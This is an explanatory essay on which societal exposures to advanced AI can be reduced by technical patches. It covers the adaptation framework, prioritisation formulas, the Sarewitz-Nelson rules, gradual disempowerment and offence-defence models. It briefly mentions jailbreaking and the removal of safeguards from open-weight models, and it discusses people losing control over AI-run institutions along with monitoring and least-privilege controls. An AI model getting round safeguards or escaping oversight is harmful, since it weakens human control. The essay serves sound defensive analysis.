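# Which societal exposures to advanced AI can be reduced by technical means, and how to judge this before starting a defensive project

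## What it means to patch a societal exposure to AI

Advanced AI means AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities. A societal exposure is a way that misused or failing AI can harm people through systems society depends on. For example, a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never used the model. A benefits office that lets an AI system make its decisions can harm claimants without anyone intending it.

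Six exposures cover many of the harms that researchers discuss. Software flaws are weaknesses in programs that let an attacker in, and AI agents can now find some that were previously unknown. Critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals, runs on computers whose failure can kill people. Biological supply chains include the companies that make DNA to order, and an attacker might try to buy the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen from them. Media authenticity concerns whether people can tell a genuine recording from a fabricated one. Persuasion is a separate exposure because a message can change a voter's mind without faking anything. Reliance on AI for decisions grows as institutions hand over important judgements, possibly until no human can oversee them, and it can cause harm without an attacker.

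A technical patch is a tool, a standard or an engineering change outside the AI model that reduces one of these exposures. Examples include screening software at a DNA manufacturer and a backup power supply at a hospital. Laws against election interference, public awareness campaigns and changes that make the model refuse certain requests don't count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the nearly equivalent term "defensive technologies" for technologies that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it.

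Patches are one part of adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. The idea comes from climate policy, which distinguishes building flood defences from cutting emissions. Adaptation can also include laws and compensation schemes.

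Resilience is a capacity, where adaptation is an activity. Bernardi and colleagues use the word for a society's capacity to adapt. Bengio and colleagues use it more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and the broader sense is the more useful one. Against a cyberattack, for instance, a second login step on every account helps a company resist. Dividing its network into sealed-off segments lets it absorb a break-in and keep working, and offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident to a body that learns from it helps everyone adapt. ("Adapt" in that list has a narrower meaning than adaptation in general: it covers only changes that leave society less vulnerable to the next shock.)

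### From a model to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues break the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim. A company builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages (development). The model becomes available to users, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to reach sensitive files (use). Someone falls for a message, and the criminal gains access (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result (impact).

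At the first two steps, the only way to prevent this is to change the model or control access to it. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or release it in stages. It can also offer the model only through an interface it controls, and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call all of these capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation begins at the third step and takes a different form at each of the last three steps.

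Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely. The arms manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has more trouble reaching them. The state can also prosecute phishers. Bernardi and colleagues count this as avoidance because, although punishment comes after the crime, most of its value is in deterring criminals beforehand.

A defender assumes that the criminal will send the messages and tries to stop them from working. Software can warn staff about suspect emails, and training can teach staff to spot them. The manufacturer can also restrict its most sensitive files to a handful of people and require each of them to get a colleague's approval before opening the files, so that one stolen password gives access to very little.

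Remedies apply after a break-in has succeeded. If the company has planted false and misleading documents on its servers, the buyer can't be sure what he has bought. Stolen documents are also often of little use without unwritten know-how, so governments can make it less attractive for staff who have that know-how to work for the foreign state. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the paper's authors, uses the example of phishing for money instead, where a better spam filter is a defence and insurance for the victims is a remedy.

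The warning software, access controls, spam filter and decoy documents are technical patches, while staff training, prosecution and insurance are non-technical. Engineering can therefore help at more than one point on the chain, but there is nearly always a non-technical alternative at the same point. Anyone proposing a technical patch should be able to explain why that alternative wouldn't work as well.

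Where to divide the causal chain into use, harm and impact is partly a matter of choice. Bernardi and colleagues advise picking one use, harm or impact of interest and working out the other steps from there. This choice can change whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy. They list backup power for hospitals as a remedy because they take the initial harm to be an attack that takes infrastructure offline. If the initial harm were instead a ventilator stopping, the same backup power would be a defence. This is a reason to distrust any claim that a tool "fixes" an exposure until its author has named the harm.

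The chain is also easier to apply to some exposures than to others. Phishing involves a specific event that can be blocked. For reliance on AI for decisions, Bernardi and colleagues describe the initial harm as AI alone coming to make high-stakes decisions on a large scale, without effective human oversight. This harm has no specific date or culprit. Most of the responses they suggest are rules and institutions, such as limits on automation in certain roles, requirements for human approval, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. They offer these as illustrations without arguing for their merits, so the shortage of tools on the list is weak evidence that no tools exist. It is consistent, though, with the suspicion that a patch needs something fairly definite to act on.

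### Why work outside the model at all

Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why making AI models safer won't be enough to deal with the problems that start with them.

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had needed. Better training algorithms and better chips caused this change, and they lower the cost of training other models too. A rule that covers all models above a fixed level of capability will therefore apply to more and smaller developers each year, perhaps eventually including private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think enforcing such a rule would be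 both impractical and undesirable, though they allow that rules aimed at whichever models are currently the most capable may stay workable for longer.

Safeguards also fail, and some developers leave them out. The French company Mistral released some models without them so that users could test and refine their own moderation. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, and a small team can cheaply remove its safeguards. Users without the parameters can try jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that it gets around the safeguards. Models also leak. Meta's Llama was on the open internet a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. A phisher needs only one capable model without working safeguards, but the arms manufacturer's access controls protect its files whichever model wrote the email.

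Even effective limits on AI models hinder beneficial uses. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a medical student or a vaccine researcher. Adaptation can sometimes block the harmful use at a later step without affecting the beneficial ones.

Limits on models still matter. Bernardi and colleagues say their main worry about their paper is that people will conclude otherwise. They point out that adaptation measures fail too, and that having some in place doesn't entitle a developer to release whatever it likes. Limiting models and adapting to them also help each other, since a staged release gives everyone else time to prepare.

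Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as defence in depth, which means layering several protections so that nobody depends on just one. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of phishing attempts and a company's filter stops 90% of what remains. Then 1% gets through, against 10% with either layer alone. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a criminal skilled enough to get round the safeguards is probably better than average at getting round the filter. Even so, two weaker layers can together stop more attempts than a single fairly good one.

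### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many exposures could use more work, and money and skilled people are limited. Philanthropists have a formula for this kind of choice. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. The quantitative version goes back to Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, who modelled research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours then turned it into a scoring system. In words:

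good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

These factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate units and gives good done per dollar. Tractability matters most for telling fixable exposures from those that are hard to fix. It is how much of a problem a given amount of additional work would remove. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that would go away if direct effort doubled, with possible scores from 0.01% to 100%. The organisation's *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, and by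 only 1% where it is slow.

Two invented problems show what the formula does with an extra million dollars a year.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Good done per percentage point solved | $100 million | $5 million |
| Share solved by doubling effort | 1% | 20% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
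| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.001% | 2% |
| Harm averted by the extra $1 million | $100,000 | $10 million |

Problem A is twenty times as bad as problem B, but a project on A averts only ten cents of harm per dollar spent, while a project on B averts ten dollars. Some of this gap is due to crowding. If A received only $10 million a year, as B does, an extra million would avert $10 million of harm on either problem, because A would be twenty times as important but also twenty times harder to reduce.

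The table treats returns as linear, so a tenth of a doubling solves a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are more likely to be logarithmic, with each doubling solving about the same amount. The averted harm would then be roughly $144,000 for A and $13.8 million for B, and the ranking doesn't change. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of an important problem that may make a poor project. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

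The formula is easy to abuse because an advocate can choose how broadly to describe a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than "global health", which includes malaria. Similarly, "phishing emails to hospital staff" will look more tractable than "cyberattacks". Comparisons are fair only between problems defined about equally broadly.

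*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 critique, raises a more serious objection, at least for technical patches. It argues that the formula does not work where progress does little or no good until the job is complete. Many patches are like that. If the arms manufacturer puts its new filter on half its mailboxes, the criminal writes to the other half, and the money spent so far has bought very little. The *ITN framework* entry likewise recommends the formula only for problems with diminishing returns. For an all-or-nothing patch, it is better to compare the cost of the complete job with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of finishing.

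Tractability still has to be scored, and 80,000 Hours calls it typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it means predicting the future. Good trials of an existing fix are the best guide. Without those, one can look for an untested idea that is cheap to test, or for a strong track record in a neighbouring field. If there is neither, the score depends on judgement, for which the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson have proposed some rules.

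### Can be patched, in time, and in practice

People who call an exposure "fixable" may mean that a patch could work, that it could work soon enough, or that it will be used. Suppose a filter stops 90% of AI-written phishing in a laboratory test, so the exposure can be at least partly patched. If engineers need three more years to make the filter reliable on real mail, and criminals already have the model, much of the harm will happen before the filter is ready. If only 30% of companies ever install it, it will stop at most 27% of attacks spread evenly across companies, and fewer once criminals learn which companies don't have it and target them.

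Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature. Older technologies give reason to hope that patches can work. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags helped, but so did speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving, so the fall in deaths alone doesn't show how much the engineering contributed.

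Cars also spread over most of a century. AI is moving faster, and a patch has to be ready before the dangerous capability passes from a few leading developers to everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues add that some harms may be hard to reverse. Their example is a labour market shock that sets off political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. A late patch for such a harm may be worth almost nothing, but the formula leaves this out because "share of the problem solved" doesn't take into account when the patch is ready.

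A patch that works and arrives in time may still go unused. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, institutions without the money or skill to act, and poor coordination between countries. Bengio and colleagues point to weak incentives, since the benefits of resilience are spread across everyone, so each party invests too little, and AI developers bear only part of the risk they create. Problems in one system can also delay the recovery of another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail.

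This complicates the appeal of neglected problems, where low spending makes an extra dollar go further in the formula. If hospitals spend nothing on a weakness because they have no staff to install a fix, a better fix will go uninstalled too. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and a lack of staff to install a fix is a good reason.

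## Rules for telling which problems technology can fix

Scoring tractability takes judgement, and people have argued since the 1960s about which problems engineers can solve. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how far engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. He called the result a technological fix, and the debate adopted the term. Such a fix either removes the problem without changing anyone's attitudes or changes it so that it is easier to solve.

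Weinberg argues that social problems are harder to solve than technical ones because more people have to change their minds. A social problem exists because many people, each for their own reasons, behave in a way that harms society, and a reformer has to win over each of them. Technical problems involve far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, Weinberg says, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. He applies the same reasoning to contraception, since a woman has to take the pill every day but has to agree to an intrauterine device only once. Similarly, a car that protects its occupants in a crash saves lives even if people go on driving drunk.

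It helps to think of a technical patch as reducing the number of decisions people have to make, though some remain. If a company trains its staff to spot phishing, every employee has to be careful with every email, whereas a filter only needs one administrator to install and maintain it.

Weinberg named the technological fix but didn't invent the idea. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces it to Howard Scott, an American who campaigned after the First World War for engineers to run society. Scott often cited the example of streetcars, where laws, policing and public education had not stopped passengers from falling off the crowded outside platforms. Engineers solved the problem by building cars without the platforms.

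### What the critics objected to

Weinberg made several of the main objections to technological fixes himself. He conceded that they tend to be incomplete, that they can replace one social problem with another, and that they are "metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than preaching had, though he called that peace terribly fragile. He also agreed that technology would never replace social reform, but he thought it could give reformers more options and, above all, more time.

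A defense against advanced AI can be valuable even if it only buys time. A patch that holds for just three years is enough if the people it protects replace their old computers in that time. If they treat the patch as permanent and put off the replacement, they may end up worse off than before.

According to Johnston, other early scholarly critics called Weinberg "reductionistic", meaning that an engineer defines the problem by what he can measure and ignores the rest. The philosopher Arne Naess objected that fixes protect current ways of life and the interests that benefit from them. Another philosopher, Alan Drengson, thought a short-term fix could hide the source of a larger problem. Johnston also worries about power, because the companies and governments that offer a fix usually also decide what the problem is, and the people who live with the result may never learn that anyone described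 the problem differently.

Weinberg's example of cigarette filters shows that these objections can be right. According to Johnston, Weinberg argued that filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns. Filters spare smokers the effort of quitting, but people who smoke filtered cigarettes still get lung cancer, and smokers who trust the filter have less reason to quit.

The objection about hidden causes has less force when the defender can't change the cause anyway. A hospital can't reform the criminals who attack it, but a good defence makes its patients safer whether or not anyone else does. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson defend technological fixes on similar grounds. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes them as saying that fixes offer no "path to moral absolution", only "technical resolution". People can go on disagreeing about values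 while the harm shrinks. But Pielke notes that if the goal is to change how people behave, a technology that lets them carry on as before won't count as a solution. His example is contraception, which some people see as the answer to unwanted pregnancies and others as permission for immoral behaviour.

A funder can't use any of this to choose between two proposals. For example, cigarette filters and streetcar doors both let people carry on as before, but only the doors worked well.

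### The three rules

"Three Rules for Technological Fixes", an essay by Sarewitz and Nelson (*Nature*, December 2008), proposes a way to tell such cases apart. It compares two things that nearly everyone wants for children, protection from disease and the ability to read. Researchers have worked hard on both, with very different results.

**The cause-effect rule.** The technology has to contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, a summary by Sarewitz's university, explains that vaccines deal with almost all the variables that matter for preventing a disease. They therefore work reliably even in a US health care system that Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional". A reading method contains much less of what makes a child literate, because the outcome also depends on the teacher, the other pupils, the school's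 budget and whether the child has had breakfast. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill takes Sarewitz and Nelson's major point to be that vaccines work everywhere, while the best way to teach reading varies with the setting.

The **testability rule** is that people need fairly uncontroversial criteria for judging whether the technology works. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in a single year in the early 1950s and none by 2000. Results that clear let doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators work together without first settling their other differences. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their objections haven't stopped the technology from advancing. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

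Vaccination succeeded so well, Pielke points out, that most Americans have never met anyone with polio, so today's parents have to trust public health officials instead of their own experience. Defensive work on AI will often have the same problem. If a patch prevents an attack, its funder sees nothing happen, just as if nobody had attacked.

**The technical-core rule.** Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardised technical core. For vaccination, that core is the vaccine, which came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, well before anyone had a theory of immunity. Researchers have improved it ever since. Covid vaccines arrived quickly partly because scientists had already studied messenger RNA technology for decades. Teaching has a weak core. Nelson's slides *the uneven evolution of human know how* suggest this is because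 good teaching takes skill and varies from case to case, so a tight routine often makes it worse.

Where knowledge isn't built into a technology, people have to apply it through training, incentives, organisations or public policy. Sarewitz and Nelson think this makes improvement much harder. In *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Sarewitz contrasts Covid vaccines with masks. How much a mask helps depends on its material, how its wearer puts it on and how close other people stand. He says that uncertainty about masks has changed little in a century. He also warns against treating vaccines as a model for other problems, calling them "an exception, not an exemplar". A patch can therefore be worth having even if it works much less well than a vaccine.

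Research on a problem needn't stop because the problem fails these rules. According to the ASU News summary, Sarewitz advises against advertising such research as likely to solve the problem in the short or medium term. Funders should describe it as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches, with a significant chance of failure.

According to Hill, Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change and concluded that research should focus on air capture, which means removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, rather than on energy sources with low or zero emissions. Others can now check this recommendation. Air capture scores well because a machine can remove the gas no matter who emitted it, and anyone can measure how much it has removed.

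The results were poor for at least the next decade and a half. Scientific American's *Carbon-Reduction Plans Rely on Tech That Doesn’t Exist* describes the Orca plant in Iceland, which was promoted as the largest of its kind. It removed about 4,000 tons a year at $600 to $1,000 a ton, while Microsoft alone produced nearly 14 million tons in 2021. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) argued that the $500 needed to capture one ton could prevent 20 tons or more if spent elsewhere. It also claimed that air capture will always be too expensive, but that is a forecast, and costs may fall. Still, the case shows a gap in the rules, because a technology can meet all three and cost too much to make a meaningful difference.

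### Turning the rules into scores

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, the economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz try to make the rules more precise. They argue that meeting the rules can't guarantee technical progress, because invention always involves surprises, and that progress can also happen when the rules aren't met. Alessandro Volta had no body of theory to guide him and no standard core to improve when he discovered the electric battery, and his first results were coincidental. The economists therefore use the rules to screen out unpromising routes, because they think progress goes more smoothly where the rules hold.

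Their method starts with experts, who score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. The average or the most common answer becomes the technology's score on that rule. A function then combines the three scores into one, and Almudi and colleagues require it to satisfy five axioms:

- *Boundary conditions:* three zeros give 0, and three ones give 1.
- *Monotonicity:* a higher score on one rule never lowers the result.
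- *Symmetry:* the order of the scores makes no difference, so the rules count equally.
- *Veto:* a zero on any rule makes the result 0, however good the other scores are.
- *Neutral element:* a perfect score on one rule drops out, leaving the result to the other two.

The scores can't be combined with an ordinary average, because a zero must rule a technology out. A technology with scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 would average 0.6, even if its zero means that it has no connection with the problem. Multiplying the scores gives zero instead, and Almudi and colleagues use a form of multiplication.

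A zero on one rule shouldn't veto a project, because Volta made progress even though an expert could easily have given his early work two zeros. It makes more sense to ask anyone who still wants to fund such a project to explain why it might succeed despite the zero.

Before multiplying, Almudi and colleagues convert each score *p* into a level of confidence that depends on the decision-maker's temperament. For a cautious person they use 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which lowers scores below 0.5 and raises scores above it, so 0.2 becomes 0.104 and 0.8 becomes 0.896. For someone desperate to try something new they use a curve that rises quickly from the start, so 0.2 becomes about 0.29. With equal weights, the final result is the cube root of the product of the three confidence levels. Almudi and colleagues then suggest backing every technology above some threshold, such as 0.5, and not only the best one,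 because nobody can be sure which will succeed.

Almudi and colleagues test the method on dyes. Until the mid-nineteenth century, dyers extracted colours from plants, insects and minerals, using local recipes and knowing little of the chemistry. On the three rules, natural dyes score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, while synthetic dyes score 0.8 on each. The cautious formula gives 0.18 for natural dyes and 0.90 for synthetic ones. The ranking matches history, but this is weak evidence for the method, because the people assigning the scores already knew which dyes had succeeded.

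Large-scale energy storage is a better test, since the answer was still open. Batteries scored 0.5 on every rule, and the cautious formula gave them 0.5 overall, the best result of five options. Pumped hydropower, which stores energy by moving water uphill, scored 0.36 on the cautious formula and 0.54 on the eager one. Almudi and colleagues doubted that either would solve the problem, and thought that batteries big enough to do so were physically infeasible. Grid operators have since installed gigawatts of batteries. Most of these hold only a few hours of supply, which falls short of the complete solution Almudi and colleagues had in mind, but a 0.5 for batteries now looks pessimistic. The cautious formula ranked batteries first, but the experts' scores were too low, and no formula can correct that.

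### An illustration with three exposures

The table below applies the rules to exposures from AI. All the scores are invented for illustration. A memory error is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, which attackers can exploit to take over a machine.

| | Repair of memory errors | Prevention of political persuasion by AI | Backup power for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
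| Cause-effect | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Testability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Technical core | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.648 | 0.018 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

Repairing a memory error removes the flaw an attacker would use, so it scores high on cause and effect. It scores slightly lower on testability because programmers can check that the original attack no longer works, but have more trouble showing that the repair hasn't broken something else. Researchers also have a solid technical core to improve, including languages that prevent most such errors and tools that detect them.

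Persuasion scores poorly on every criterion. A message is only one influence on a vote, and blocking it leaves the voter's other reasons in place. Persuasion scores lowest on testability because people don't agree on what success would be. Some would call a message manipulation and others would call it effective campaigning, so they might disagree about whether a tool that reduced such messages had done good or harm. Software can label or filter some messages, but that gives the problem only a small technical core.

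The table combines the scores in two ways that respect the veto, by taking their product and by taking their minimum. Almudi and colleagues don't consider the minimum, but it meets all five of their axioms. Memory repair scores higher than persuasion under both, so a funder choosing between those two can use either formula. However, memory repair scores 36 times as high as persuasion by the product and only four times as high by the minimum.

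Choosing between the product and the minimum can also reverse a ranking, as it does for backup power and memory repair. It is easy to tell whether a generator works, and hospitals have used them for decades, but a generator does nothing about an attack on patient records, and its fuel runs out. The product ranks backup power slightly ahead because it has only one weakness, while the minimum ranks memory repair ahead because its worst score is better than backup power's.

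The two formulas also lead to different choices about what to do next. Suppose researchers found a much more direct way to block AI persuasion and raised its cause-effect score from 0.3 to 0.6. The product would double, from 0.018 to 0.036, but the minimum would stay at 0.2 because people would still disagree about what counts as success. The minimum is more helpful to a team deciding what to work on because it identifies the bottleneck.

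Another drawback of multiplying the scores is that it treats the rules as independent, when one weakness can lower several scores at once. If nobody can define harmful persuasion, engineers can't aim a tool at it, testers can't measure the tool and developers can't agree on a standard version. The product then counts one problem three times. Almudi and colleagues found the reverse with synthetic dyes, where advances in chemistry raised all three scores together. Because the scores can rise or fall together, a product of 0.018 doesn't mean a 1.8% chance of success.

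Thresholds need similar care. A project that scores 0.7 on each of the three rules has a minimum of 0.7 but a product of 0.343, so it passes a cut-off of 0.5 if the minimum is used and fails if the product is used. The safest practice is to publish all three scores and use the combined figure only to sort a long list.

### The hardest case: relying on AI for decisions

Unlike the exposures in the table, growing reliance on AI for decisions may involve no single event for a defender to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the systems they depend on even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

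They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, and ask why. One reason is that people steer these systems openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that the systems can't run without people. A government needs workers to pay taxes and officials to carry out its orders, so it has to keep enough of them reasonably content. Companies need employees and customers. If AI can do the work and the thinking, these systems depend less on people, and people lose some of the influence that this dependence gave them.

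Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human judgement at every step will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward results that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. The effects also spread between domains, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could eventually become irreversible.

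A problem can arise even when no component is at fault. Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that decides claims faster than its clerks and makes fewer mistakes. The finance ministry sees the savings and cuts the budget for clerks. Claimants start using AI to write their appeals, and the appeals body buys its own system to keep up. Ten years later, nobody at the office can decide a difficult claim, and a minister who dislikes the results has no one to ask for an alternative. Each purchase was sensible at the time. Replacing the first system with one that follows its instructions perfectly would change very little, because the office would need clerks even less.

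This exposure scores close to zero on the cause-effect rule. Its cause is a set of incentives, such as the ministry's budget and pressure from other offices, that lie outside any device in the benefits office. Testability is also poor, because faster and more accurate decisions look like progress on every chart the office keeps, while people disagree about how much human control is worth giving up for them. There is no technical core, comparable to a vaccine, for researchers to improve. The objection about goals from the debate over technological fixes also applies fully, because a fix lets people carry on as they were, and the harm here lies in how institutions operate.

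*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford necessities. Much of the risk management would therefore have to come late in the pathway, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, which is mostly work for governments.

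#### Replies to the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this argument overstates the influence of technology and understates that of people. He cites the historian Alex Roland, for whom a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people's response to AI will depend on what they believe about it as well as on what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money. If enough people come to believe that AI is pushing them aside, they may organise against it long before the process is complete.

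This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, where earlier choices make later ones hard to undo, and emotional attachment to AI, both of which could make people more reliant. He also offers his historical comparisons as aids to thinking, not as predictions. Nor does his reply make the exposure more patchable. He expects political and social forces to slow the process, so if he is right, the exposure may shrink without any help from engineers.

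One can also accept the incentives but deny that all reliance is harmful. If an AI system wrongly rejects fewer claims than the clerks did, the claimants are better off. The harm begins when the office can no longer notice that the system has gone wrong, or can notice but can't do anything about it. Engineers can work on this narrower problem.

#### The parts that remain technical

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study how people might lose control of AI systems, but set gradual disempowerment aside as too uncertain. They recommend the principle of least privilege from computer security, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. In the benefits office, the AI could read a claim and draft a decision but not release the money. They also recommend monitoring by people and other AI systems, and controls that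 limit what a system can affect.

Access controls are a mature technology, so engineers have something to build on. Keeping the limits in place is harder. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more important settings with wider permissions. A permission system can enforce whatever limit the office chooses, but the office could loosen that limit next year if it decides that approving each payment takes too long.

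Another technical part is an audit record, which would store the evidence the AI system used, the model version, the system's recommendation, and who accepted or changed it. Audit records directly address one narrow problem, that nobody can later work out why a claimant lost her money. They are also easy to test by giving an outside reviewer a hundred old cases and counting how many she can reconstruct. The tools needed, databases and signed logs, already exist. But the records help only if somebody reads them and has the authority to act on what they find.

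The office could also make delegation easier to reverse. It could keep its files in a form people can use without the AI, maintain a second route for deciding claims, and practise switching over. Once a year it could turn the system off for a day and count how many claims the staff handle correctly. Software can keep the files readable but can't keep staff in practice. Utilities that maintain manual controls in case their computers fail have the same difficulty.

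All of these parts would score far better than the exposure they belong to. That should make a funder suspicious, since narrow problems nearly always look more tractable than broad ones. An office could have flawless records and strict permissions and still be unable to function without its AI. The fixes would keep it possible to take decisions back, but they wouldn't change the incentive to hand them over. A proposal for audit records should therefore claim only that people will be able to reconstruct decisions, and nothing about disempowerment in general.

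### What the rules leave out

The rules don't account for side effects. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* gives the example of water filters made with tiny engineered particles, which could provide cheap clean water to poor communities but release the particles as toxic waste when thrown away. The filter might meet every rule and still need redesigning. Brookings also recommends giving the people who will live with a fix a say well before its developers finish, because choosing between side effects involves values as well as engineering. Keeping a complete log of decisions in a benefits office, for example, also creates a complete file on every claimant.

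The rules also leave out time, as does the formula for tractability. They cover whether research is likely to make progress, but likely progress doesn't mean that the patch will be ready before criminals have the capability.

The largest omission is an opponent who adapts. Reading is hard to teach, but no opponent is trying to defeat the teaching method. Viruses change through mutation and selection, but they can't study a vaccine before deciding where to strike. Criminals can buy the same email filter as their victims and rewrite their messages until one gets through, or abandon a well-defended route altogether. In the illustration, memory repair scored 0.9 for cause and effect because a repair removes the flaw. For break-ins, the right score may be much lower, since an attacker who can no longer use the flaw may steal a password instead. How much lower depends on how much money and effort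 it takes him to switch.

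## Models of attack and defence

Research on conflict is largely about opponents who adapt. One of its central concepts is the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the balance as a ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

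*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a single offence-defence ratio makes sense only if it stays the same however much the two sides spend, and often it doesn't. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can go round it, so a country that doubles its spending to finish the wall gets far more than twice the protection. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, didn't extend it along the border with Belgium. Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded.

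An AI tool that finds software flaws helps criminals as well as the programmers who want to fix them, so better tools amount to more effort on both sides. Which side gains depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both efforts grow.

### Why growth can favour attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't yet know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with

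A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D is larger than N. The fraction (N − D)/N is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, and the attacker can use nearly everything he finds. At this stage, more searching by both sides gives him more usable flaws. But as the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker's chance of finding one the defender has missed eventually falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern for invading armies, because small armies leave gaps in the front line that an invader can attack in force, while large ones can fill the whole front.

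For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none remain. They report that the pattern still holds if both sides tend to find the same flaws or if later flaws are harder to find. It depends much more on the assumption that a fixed system has finitely many flaws, because a defender could never find them all if there were infinitely many.

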